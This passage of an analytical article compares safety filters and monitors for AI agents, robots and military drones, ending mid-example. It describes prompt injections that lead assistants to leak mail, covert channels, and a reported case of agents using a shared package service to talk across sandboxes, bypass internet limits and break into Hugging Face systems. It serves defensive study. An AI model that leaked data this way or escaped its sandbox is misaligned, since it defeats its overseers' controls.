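The benchmark records are short, averaging nine turns and about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in ATBench and 13 steps in StepShield. But OpenAI describes work that may continue for hours, days or weeks. At ATBench's rate of about 440 tokens per turn, a session of 5,000 turns would produce 2.2 million tokens, and a monitor that rereads the whole record at each check would have to process roughly that much every time near the end. Language-model monitors may also lose track of early instructions in a long record, as OpenAI found its agents did.

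One remedy is to shorten the record. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that compresses a long trajectory before judging it and tries to keep the evidence of risk. The filter state then consists of the summary, so a designer has to guess in advance which details will matter, and a detail that the summary leaves out can't affect the verdict.

For some rules the guess is fairly easy. A short list of the user's restrictions and the system's earlier refusals would probably have been enough to raise suspicion in both of OpenAI's cases. Such a list stays small however long the session runs, but it covers only the dangers somebody thought to include.

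Other facts never enter the record. In one of TRACE's failures, an agent raised the speed of an assembly line. Each tool call was legitimate and the update succeeded, but the log didn't include the line's maximum safe speed, so no one could have determined from even the full record whether the change was dangerous.

### False alarms over days of work

A judge with a low false-alarm rate on short runs can still raise too many false alarms in a long session. In the StepShield test, the language-model judge wrongly flagged 5.6% of clean runs. If false alarms are independent and equally likely at every step, the rate is about 0.45% per step, and the chance of at least one false alarm rises quickly as a session gets longer.

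| Steps in the session | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5.6% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 36% | 0.5 |
| 500 | 90% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 4.5 |

In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because the same harmless habit can trigger the monitor repeatedly. More long sessions would then finish without interruption, but the others would be interrupted many times. Someone who has dismissed four false alarms may well dismiss the fifth without looking, and OpenAI's design relies on that person's judgement. The company describes the first version of its monitor as deliberately conservative and is still tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

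Real misbehaviour is rare, which makes this worse. Felicia and colleagues calculate that about 60% of their judge's alarms would be correct if 8.1% of runs went wrong. If one run in a thousand went wrong, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

Operators can set a much higher threshold for an alarm. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor, disclosed in March 2026, produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months from tens of millions of internal coding trajectories. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported on their own, but that is little evidence of how well it detected incidents nobody noticed. It reviewed actions only after the agent had taken them.

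## Permitted reads and permitted sends that leak data

An office assistant built on a language model may reasonably be allowed to read its user's mail, open web pages and send messages. If a web page contains a prompt injection that tells the assistant to forward the user's latest contract to a stranger, the assistant may open the page, read the contract and send it. A filter that judges each action separately will allow all three steps because each is permitted.

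Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Its three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An assistant that can only read and send mail already has all three, because the inbox is private and anyone can write to it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes withholding one part. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta's rule limits an agent to two of these properties in any one session:

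- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates with the outside.

The last item is broader than Willison's, since it includes actions that do damage without leaking data, such as deleting a file. If a job needs all three, Meta wants the agent supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

A monitor needs only three bits of memory to enforce this rule, one per property, to record whether the session has used it. But the rule stops Meta's own example assistant, Email-Bot, from doing its whole job unsupervised, because Email-Bot has all three properties: it summarises new mail from various senders, searches the old inbox and sends replies. The rule is also coarse. It is based on what the agent can do, not on where the data went, so it restricts a reply that says "Thanks" as much as a reply that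 quotes a contract.

### Channels never meant to carry data

Computer scientists worried about permitted programs leaking data long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure the program passes none of it on. Blocking the obvious outputs isn't enough. For example, the program may legitimately send its owner a bill, and the amount could encode a few digits of the customer's data.

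Lampson separated intended outputs like the bill from *covert channels*, which nobody meant to carry information. For example, a program can alternate between heavy computation and waiting, which slows the machine in a pattern that another program can read by timing its own work. An agent can similarly leak data through the timing of its messages or the order in which it opens web pages, and a filter on the "send" command covers none of these channels.

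### Why one run can't show a leak

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a strict definition of "no leak", which they called *noninterference*, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). It requires that two runs of a program with the same public inputs produce the same public outputs, however much their secret inputs differ. For a language model, whose output is partly random, we compare the probabilities of the outputs.

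Suppose two assistants can read a company's private mail, and each posts one line on a public page every evening.

| | Mail mentions a takeover | Mail mentions no takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A posts | "No news" | "No news" |
| Assistant B posts | "Big news" | "No news" |

Assistant A satisfies noninterference and assistant B doesn't. But on an evening with no takeover, both read the same mail and post the same line, so their traces are identical. A monitor that has only this trace must give both the same verdict, and it will be wrong about one of them, because the two differ in what assistant B would have posted on another evening.

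Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such rules in *Hyperproperties* (2010). An ordinary policy accepts or rejects each trace separately, while a hyperproperty accepts or rejects the whole set of traces a system could produce. Noninterference is a hyperproperty that depends on pairs of traces, so a tester can refute it with two runs but can't check it by watching only one.

The read-then-send automaton would stop assistant B from leaking, but it would also stop assistant A from posting its harmless line.

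### Tracking where data came from

Two systems from 2025, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, are meant to provide a rule with smaller drawbacks by tracking where data came from instead of judging what the text says. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES.

Both build on Willison's earlier idea, which uses two language models. A *planner* chooses actions but doesn't normally read untrusted text, and a *quarantined model* reads the text but can't use any tools. In CaMeL, the planner writes a short program for the task, and the software that runs it checks where the data came from at each tool call (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). In FIDES, the planner chooses one step at a time and can react to what it finds.

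FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. An *integrity* label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label lists the people who may read it. When data from several sources are combined, the result is untrusted if any source was, and only people who may read every source may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

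It is hard to know which parts of its input a language model used for an answer. FIDES therefore gives the answer the combined label of everything the model read. If the planner read a single untrusted email, all its later decisions would count as untrusted too, and FIDES would have to block most of what it did next. To avoid this, FIDES hides the email from the planner. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the three latest emails, sent to a colleague on Slack:

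1. The planner reads the request, which is trusted, and calls the mail tool.
2. The tool returns three emails with the label "untrusted". FIDES stores their text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the contents of that variable. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable, which is also untrusted.
4. The planner calls the message tool, giving the colleague's name as the recipient and the second variable as the text.
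5. FIDES checks the labels on this call. The choice of tool and recipient came from the user's request alone, so FIDES fills in the summary and sends it.

An instruction hidden in one of the emails can spoil the summary, perhaps by making it blank, but it can't change the recipient or trigger another message.

The check in the last step can apply two rules. The first allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it is trusted. A stricter version also requires the action's contents to be trusted, which would protect the summary but block this task. The second rule allows data to be sent only if every recipient may read it. This rule limits what an injection can leak but doesn't stop the injection itself.

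Some tasks depend on what the emails say, such as "If one of them asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar." The planner needs to receive information about whether any email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An attacker who controls an email can flip the answer, but one bit can't hold a new instruction, so an operator may decide to let the planner act on the answer.

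FIDES guarantees less than noninterference. It stops the agent from copying data to the wrong place, but an outsider may still infer something from which tools the agent calls. If a meeting appears in a shared calendar, anyone who can open the calendar can guess that an email asked for one. Costa and colleagues chose this guarantee because full noninterference would more or less bring back the ban on every public action after a secret read.

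### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding text in variables reduced this to 21, and adding the label checks reduced it to zero.

The zero is limited evidence that the defense would work in practice. The researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if an attack in the benchmark used it, but a real operator has no list of the fields that attacks will use. They also didn't count a few injections that the benchmark recorded as successes, including some messages that their rules permit.

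The next table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With label checks alone, the ordinary agent completes far fewer tasks in every area except travel, where the rules let many tools run on untrusted data. Hiding the text recovers part of the loss. The rest occurs because GPT-4o often mixed up variables or made unnecessary calls. A better model helps with these errors. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

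A better model can't recover the other lost tasks. In several banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. The file is untrusted, so the checks block the payment. A genuine bill and a forged one carry the same label, so a filter that decides by labels must treat them the same way.

Confidentiality labels have a related problem, because each new source can shorten the list of permitted readers but never lengthen it. If an assistant has read one file that only Ana and the user may see and another that only Ben and the user may see, it can then write only to the user, even about something that appeared in neither file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion" and suggests several ways to make labels more precise, such as removing an input and measuring how much the model's actions change. It treats tracking labels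 through a language model as an open problem.

### Asking a person less often

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that tables like the one above are unfair to label checks. In practice, many agents without labels ask the user to approve every consequential action. In the usual comparison, such an agent gets credit for every task it finishes, however many approvals it needed, while an agent with label checks fails any task where a check would require even one approval.

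Their system, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and rules, so it can look for a plan that won't break the rules. Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* untrusted data, which makes that data trusted from then on. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. The table gives results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

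| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 35.5% | 32 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 19 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With a different model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals and FIDES needed 37, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks overall. So labels can reduce interruptions enough to be worth using, even where they also block some tasks.

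These figures are based on a user who approves every legitimate request and catches every malicious one. People may well be more careful when they get fewer requests. But an endorsement covers more than a single approval, so a user who endorses an email without noticing an instruction hidden in it has approved everything the agent does because of it.

### Proving that nothing leaks

A tracker that follows labels during a run can miss a leak for the reason Clarkson and Schneider's work explains. Suppose a program sets a public flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a bank balance is low. When the balance is low, the program changes the flag and the tracker marks it as secret. When the balance is high, the program skips that step, so the flag stays public even though its "yes" reveals that the balance is high.

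Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a flaw of this kind in CaMeL's tracker. They designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and used proof-checking software to verify that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference, including programs that a language model writes during the task. The proof does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. One run may reveal only one bit that way, but an outer program that keeps restarting the task could collect many bits.

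LLMbda also lets a program endorse untrusted data, which gives up some protection against manipulation but keeps the guarantee about secrets. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL completed 37.5% with its checks on, roughly half its rate without them. An agent written in LLMbda completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on.

The LLMbda agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs, but labels explain only part of this result. In two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool that a sensible plan for the user's task would never include. Making the plan before reading any untrusted text is usually enough to stop those attacks. Both successful attacks were among the 423 runs in the remaining third. In each, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without the power to endorse, the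 agent blocked this attack, but it also could not complete the task when the file was genuine.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks in which an outsider writes to an assistant and talks it into revealing someone's data, without planting instructions. The paper's system, FlowSeal, labels each sensitive record with its owner, and software outside the model checks every attempt to write or share. Across the tests, between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked. With FlowSeal, the assistant completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best defence that relies on instructing the model.

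FlowSeal still needs a language model for one step, comparing outgoing text with the protected records. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains why exact tracking is difficult. Older trackers follow a value as a program copies it, but an agent may paraphrase a secret, translate it, or let it influence a later choice. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, tries to reconstruct such flows, but only after the run ends.

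### Channels nobody listed

All these systems check labels at particular points, usually when the agent calls a tool. If data leave by another route, the labels go unchecked, even if they are correct. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that it made an exception for a command that tests network connections, and that the address lookup this command triggers could carry private data to an outsider.

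Agents can also find such routes without an attacker. The same paper describes an incident during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, in which agents in separate sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages. They could both read from and write to it, so they used it to communicate, which the sandboxes were meant to prevent. They also used it to get around limits on their internet access, and they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

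*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the incident doesn't discredit controls outside the model, because well-known security principles would have closed the gaps in these ones. That is fair for the package service, since an operator who knows about the problem can give each sandbox its own read-only copy. But somebody first has to notice that a package service is also a place to leave messages, and a large system may have many such places.

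Covert channels are hard to close even when people know about them. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and network packet size from their guarantee, and Shim and colleagues also exclude side channels. An operator can obscure timing by sending every message on a fixed schedule, but this makes every user wait.

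## A robot safety filter that knows positions but not what objects are

Suppose a robot arm carries an open cup of water across a desk and passes over a laptop. The arm touches nothing, so a filter that checks for collisions allows every movement. If the cup tips, the water may ruin the laptop. As with the unlisted channels in the previous section, the harm happens in a way the filter doesn't track. But this kind of filter has a mathematical proof of safety, so we can work out exactly what the proof covers.

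### How a barrier function works

Many robot safety filters use a *control barrier function*. The filter receives the robot's *state*, *x*, which usually consists of positions and speeds. The designer chooses a safety margin, *h*(*x*), that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. Before a command reaches the motors, the filter calculates how fast the command would reduce that margin. If the margin would shrink too fast, the filter substitutes the closest acceptable command, whereas the per-action filters in earlier sections can only veto.

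Suppose the cup is moving straight down towards the laptop's keyboard, and the filter must keep it at least 5 cm above the keys. If *x* is the cup's height in centimetres, then *h*(*x*) = *x* − 5. The rule is that *h* may not shrink faster than α × *h* per second, where α is a number the designer picks. With α = 2 and an operator who wants to descend at 20 cm per second, the filter does this:

| Height *x* | Margin *h* | Fastest descent allowed | Descent the filter sends |
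|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 20 cm | 40 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
| 15 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm/s | 10 cm/s |
| 6 cm | 1 cm | 2 cm/s | 2 cm/s |
| 5 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm/s | 0 cm/s |

The cup slows down as it gets closer and never crosses the limit. At the fastest descent allowed, the margin decays exponentially, from 5 cm to about 0.7 cm after one second and 0.1 cm after two. In general, *h* at time *t* is at least *h*(0) × e^(−α*t*), which can't be negative if *h*(0) isn't.

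Real arms move in more dimensions, but the rule is the same. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard form for a robot whose state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u* under a command *u*. The filter picks the *u* that minimises the squared distance to the desired command, subject to

∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α*h*(*x*).

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes. If the robot starts with *h* at zero or above, it stays there.

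According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), this guarantee requires a safe starting state, a correct model of how the robot moves, consistent timing, and commands that the robot can carry out. The last condition can fail. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that safety limits and motor limits may conflict so that no command satisfies both. For example, an arm may be moving too fast to brake in time.

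### A variable that the guarantee doesn't cover

When the cup moves sideways at a height of 30 cm from one end of the desk to the other, the margin stays at 25 cm, so the filter passes every command unchanged. Water can still reach the keyboard, depending on how much is in the cup, *w*, and how far the cup tilts. Neither *h* nor the equation of motion contains *w*, so the filter treats a full cup and an empty one identically. In both cases, it guarantees only that the cup stays at least 5 cm above the keys.

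The arm's joint angles determine tilt, so it may well be part of *x*. But *h* does not depend on it, because a designer who knows only the shapes of objects has no reason to forbid tilting them.

The designer could improve the filter by adding *w* to the state, along with a second function that turns negative when a cup with water in it is above the laptop. The same proof would then show that the filter keeps such a cup from moving over the laptop. But someone has to think of the hazard first, and the robot needs a way to find out whether the cup has water in it.

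Many newer filters learn their state from camera images, so no designer chooses the variables. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, 2025) tested what happens when the images don't reveal the hazard. In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It did so in all 20 trials when it had both an infrared and an ordinary camera, but failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials with the ordinary camera alone.

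In the other experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Kim and colleagues set each filter's threshold so that it would let through only about 12% of spills. They then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

| Filter's sensors | Full bottle: poured anyway | Empty bottle: refused to pour |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 40% |

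The camera-only filter's miss rate and false-block rate added up to 96%, close to the 100% expected under the same-state argument for a filter that can't distinguish the two cases. Adjusting the threshold only traded one kind of error for the other. Adding a touch sensor lowered the total to 54% because it gave the filter some information about what was in the bottle.

Kim and colleagues also found a partial remedy that needs no extra sensor on the working robot. They trained a model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, and the resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But it did so at widely varying temperatures, often well before it had to. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps, but the camera images still gave it little information about when to lift it.

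### Turning common sense into barriers

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, tried to use a language model to identify the missing hazards. Their system first builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 camera images. It then separates the objects and gives each one the best-fitting label from a fixed list, such as "laptop" or "book".

It then queries a language model, GPT-4o, about the object in the robot's grip and each object in the scene. The queries cover twelve spatial relationships, including "above", "under" and "around". For example, one query is whether it is unsafe to hold a cup of water above a laptop. The system repeats each query several times and uses the majority answer. Further queries cover whether the arm should be more cautious near the object and whether the arm may rotate what it is holding. For the cup and the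 laptop, the answers are to avoid the space above the laptop, approach it cautiously and limit rotation.

The system turns these answers into constraints on the arm's motion:

- For "above", it extends the laptop's outline upwards past the robot's reach and fits a smooth shape around the result. A new barrier function is negative inside that shape, so the column of air over the laptop becomes as forbidden as the laptop itself.
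- For "caution", it makes the arm slow down sooner near the boundary. In one demonstration, the permitted rate of approach fell to a quarter of the usual value.
- For "limit rotation", it adds a penalty to the calculation that picks the nearest command. This discourages tilting but doesn't forbid it. Brunke and colleagues softened the rule so that the filter would be less likely to run out of permitted commands.

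The filter checks all the barriers together 45 times a second, including the ordinary ones against collisions. The robot can carry a dry sponge over the laptop but has to take a cup of water around it.

Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm that people steered by remote control, with 40 runs for each version. The table shows how much of the time the arm broke at least one rule in five of the eight combinations of scene and object.

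| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collision filter | With the language model's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The filter also worked on learned behaviour in a kitchen, where it stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove. It didn't slow people down in a user study, where participants moved 132 bottles an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

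The zeros are less impressive than they seem, because the system generated the rules in the last column itself. They show that the arm obeyed those rules, but not whether the rules were right.

### A proof that depends on a list

Brunke and colleagues compared the lists with more than 50 constraints they had written down as the correct answers. The language model found 99% of these constraints, and 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. They had adjusted the prompt until the model reached the accuracy they wanted on a validation set, so results on unfamiliar scenes could be worse.

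Even at 99% recall, accidents are still possible in a cluttered room. If a scene needs 20 constraints and the model has a 1% chance of missing each one independently, there is an 18% chance that it misses at least one. At 60% precision, the list for that scene would also include about 13 unnecessary rules, each of which closes off space or slows the arm.

Some hazards don't fit the questions. Water spilled beside a laptop can run underneath it even if the cup was never above the laptop. A wrong label can be as harmful as a missing rule, because a system that mistakes the laptop for a book will ask about a book. The theorem still holds in these cases, but it guarantees only that the arm will avoid the zones on its list, and nobody has verified that list.

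Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) address this more explicitly in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*. Their system, CORE, is for mobile robots that have no map of their surroundings. As the robot moves, a vision-language model examines the camera feed and works out rules, such as keeping away from the area around a wet-floor sign, which the system then turns into barriers. Ravichandran and colleagues report that CORE prevented nearly five times as many unsafe plans as methods that don't reason about context.

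CORE's guarantee is probabilistic and includes the chance that the system fails to detect a danger. This reflects the risk more accurately than a guarantee that takes the list as given, but somebody has to estimate that chance. The method also sets aside a separate share of the risk for situations in which the model can't detect the danger at all. CORE has to recognise a dangerous area before the robot enters it. If someone slides a laptop under a cup that the arm is already holding, the arm is in a forbidden zone without having moved, and a proof that assumes a safe starting state no longer applies.

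Other successors change who writes the list. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a single filter that accepts constraints in words while the robot is running, but a person or another model has to supply them. *LEASH* (2026) adds three checks to a robot controlled by a language model. The planner and all three checks share one safety policy, so a hazard missing from that policy could get past all of them.

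### Testing what models know about physical danger

The quality of the lists depends on how well models recognise everyday hazards, which Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark to measure. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, define semantic safety as the many common-sense constraints that are "hard to exhaustively enumerate", such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. They drew situations from hospital injury reports and from images altered to add a danger, then asked models whether an instruction was undesirable. The best result, 84.3% agreement with human judgements, came from a model given a written set of rules generated from the same kinds of data.

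*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which tests recognising a danger separately from responding to it. The three best models at the time picked the most likely injury from a written description in 92.3% of cases on average. Their scores were lower on video, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. The best score for judging whether an action would make things better or worse was 74%. In another test, the researchers told models the limits of a robot's body, such as a maximum lift of 20 kg, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

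Those models are a year old. In July 2026 Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby, though Google ran these comparisons itself. Google also introduced a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe calls to the software that moves the robot and whether it asks a person for help when it is unsure, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026).

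A model may recognise a danger and still go ahead. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) summarises SafeAgentBench, which has 450 hazardous household tasks in a simulator. Agents refused only 5% to 10% of them. On another benchmark, AGENTSAFE, even models that perceived the scene well refused almost nothing. Completing tasks is not evidence of safety either. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that robot policies that completed over 90% of their tabletop tasks behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of episodes.

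These results support Brunke and colleagues' decision to ask the language model directly about each hazard and enforce the answer with separate software, so that the robot's planner can't identify a danger and then ignore it.

### What an incomplete list is worth

People who defend such filters can accept that the list will never be complete. With only a collision filter, the arm carried water over books about 65% of the time, and a list that catches most such cases prevents most of the accidents. Common injuries also tend to have familiar causes. Jindal and colleagues note that falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning cause the most preventable deaths in American homes. Few of those deaths involve robots, but they suggest that a fairly short list could cover much of the risk, even if it misses many rarer accidents.

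The defenders can add that the guarantee against collisions still holds, because any movement the stricter rules allow also satisfies the looser ones. A useless rule about balloons can therefore slow the arm but can't cause it to hit the table.

This holds as long as the rules leave at least one permitted command. An arm that can stop instantly always has one, since standing still doesn't bring it closer to any fixed boundary. An arm with momentum may have none, and each added rule makes a conflict between rules more likely. So the designer has to decide in advance which rule to relax, as Brunke and colleagues did when they made the rotation rule a penalty. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a similar precaution. A vision-language model adjusts how cautious the robot is, but a cap based on distance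 and speed stops a wrong or late judgement from making the robot more aggressive than its physical situation permits.

The reply is weaker if people treat the longer list as complete and, for example, leave a laptop near the robot because they think its filter accounts for water. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or damage property.

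## Military strikes judged one at a time

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a prototype filter for armed robots in 2009. The filter, which they called an *ethical governor*, sits between an autonomous weapon and the software that controls it. It checks each lethal action before the weapon can carry it out.

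Like the robot filter, the governor uses a list of hazards and a set of distances. But some harm in war depends on how many strikes came before, or on what stops working afterwards. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether human commanders must count such harm.

### How the governor decides

The prototype controlled a simulated drone. When the drone's software proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It then applies three tests:

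1. *Prohibitions.* No active prohibition may apply. Some prohibitions come from the law of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and others from the orders for the mission.
2. *Obligation.* At least one active rule must require the attack, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Otherwise the drone continues its mission without firing.
3. *Collateral damage.* There must be a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians.

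For the third test, the governor starts with the most effective weapon. For each release point that would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition, it uses the weapon's blast radii to estimate casualties and damage to buildings, then keeps the point with the least harm. If that harm is still too great, it tries a less effective weapon, and if it runs out of weapons, it blocks the attack. So the governor can change how the drone attacks, but it can't choose a target.

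The acceptable amount of harm depends on the military importance of the target. The prototype used these values, which Arkin and his colleagues made up for the demonstration:

| Importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

In one simulation, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor allows the attack after finding a release point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

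The governor's filter state includes the type and location of the target, how certain the identification is, the people and protected buildings nearby, the available weapons, the active rules and the importance of the target. It can also include outside intelligence. The governor recomputes this evidence for each proposed attack. The design keeps no running total of civilian deaths and does not record what a building does for people elsewhere in the city. If the drone met fifty such convoys, each with a taxi beside it, the governor would allow all fifty attacks.

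Arkin's group also built a separate component that simulates guilt and takes weapons away from the robot when attacks do more harm than the governor predicted. The component keeps a kind of memory of bad predictions, so harm that the governor predicted and accepted doesn't add to that memory.

Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the US Department of Defense meant to use his design. The governor is still a useful example because it spells out a calculation that military lawyers and commanders usually make by judgement.

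### The law behind the calculation

The third test is a rough version of the rule of *proportionality*. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), this harm covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. Article 57 requires people who plan an attack to take feasible precautions to limit the harm, and forbids them to launch an attack that they expect to break the rule. If they learn only after launching an attack that it would break the rule, they must cancel or suspend it.

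The proportionality rule concerns the harm a commander expects from the information reasonably available at the time. An attack can therefore be lawful even if it unexpectedly kills many people, or unlawful even if by luck it kills nobody. Gillard notes in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018) that armies increasingly fight in densely populated areas, where attacks also damage the infrastructure for essential services.

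There is no established formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, so the governor's designers chose the numbers in its table themselves. The article also doesn't define how much fighting counts as a single attack. If a commander plans a hundred strikes to achieve one aim, the answer may depend on whether the commander compares harm and advantage for all the strikes together or for each one separately.

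### Whether doubtful strikes add up

In January 2000 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) gave its trial judgment in the Kupreškić case, which concerned an assault on the Bosnian village of Ahmići. In *The Applicable Law*, the legal part of the judgment, the judges discussed repeated attacks on military targets that may each harm civilians and fall in a grey area between clearly lawful and clearly unlawful. They wrote that it "might be warranted" to conclude that the cumulative effect of such attacks makes them unlawful, because the pattern may endanger civilians too much.

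The judges made this remark tentatively, as an example of how to use the Martens clause, an old provision that appeals to humanity and public conscience, to interpret rules that are too loose. In a later summary, the ICTY stated the point more firmly.

Later in 2000, a committee advising the ICTY prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia interpreted the judges' words more narrowly. It argued that a series of lawful attacks does not become a crime merely by being added together. It took the judges to mean a comparison of all the civilian victims with the goals of the campaign.

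The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the judges wrote about attacks of doubtful legality, while the committee's answer concerns attacks already judged lawful. The committee also had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime, which requires more than showing that an attack broke the rules.

Suppose a lawyer reviews 20 strikes and thinks each has an independent 30% chance of having been excessive. The chance that all 20 were lawful is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. The lawyer can be almost sure that at least one strike was unlawful without being able to identify which. But if the doubt comes from a single question, such as how much a certain type of target is worth, the strikes may be all lawful or all unlawful, in which case the chance that all were lawful is 70%.

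### Advantage from the whole, harm from one strike

Ten countries, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, declared when they ratified the protocol that they assess military advantage from the attack "as a whole", not from isolated parts of it. The bombing before the Normandy landings in 1944 shows why this makes sense. The Allies bombed bridges and airfields around Calais mainly to convince the Germans that the invasion would come there, so anyone who judged one of those raids by itself would have missed most of its value.

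The declarations concern advantage and leave open whether the harm must also be assessed across the whole attack. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a 2016 meeting of about 20 military, academic and government experts. Several thought a broad view of the advantage was all the more reason to take a broad view of the harm. Gillard also addresses the need to judge both by the same standard. But the experts at the meeting rejected the idea that the total damage from a campaign could affect whether a particular attack was proportionate. They thought an "attack as a whole" had to be a finite operation, though nobody has defined its limits.

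The difference can decide whether a series of strikes is acceptable. Suppose a commander plans ten strikes to disable an enemy's command network. Each strike will probably kill eight civilians and, for simplicity, contributes a tenth of the military advantage. The commander judges that disabling the network would justify at most 30 civilian deaths.

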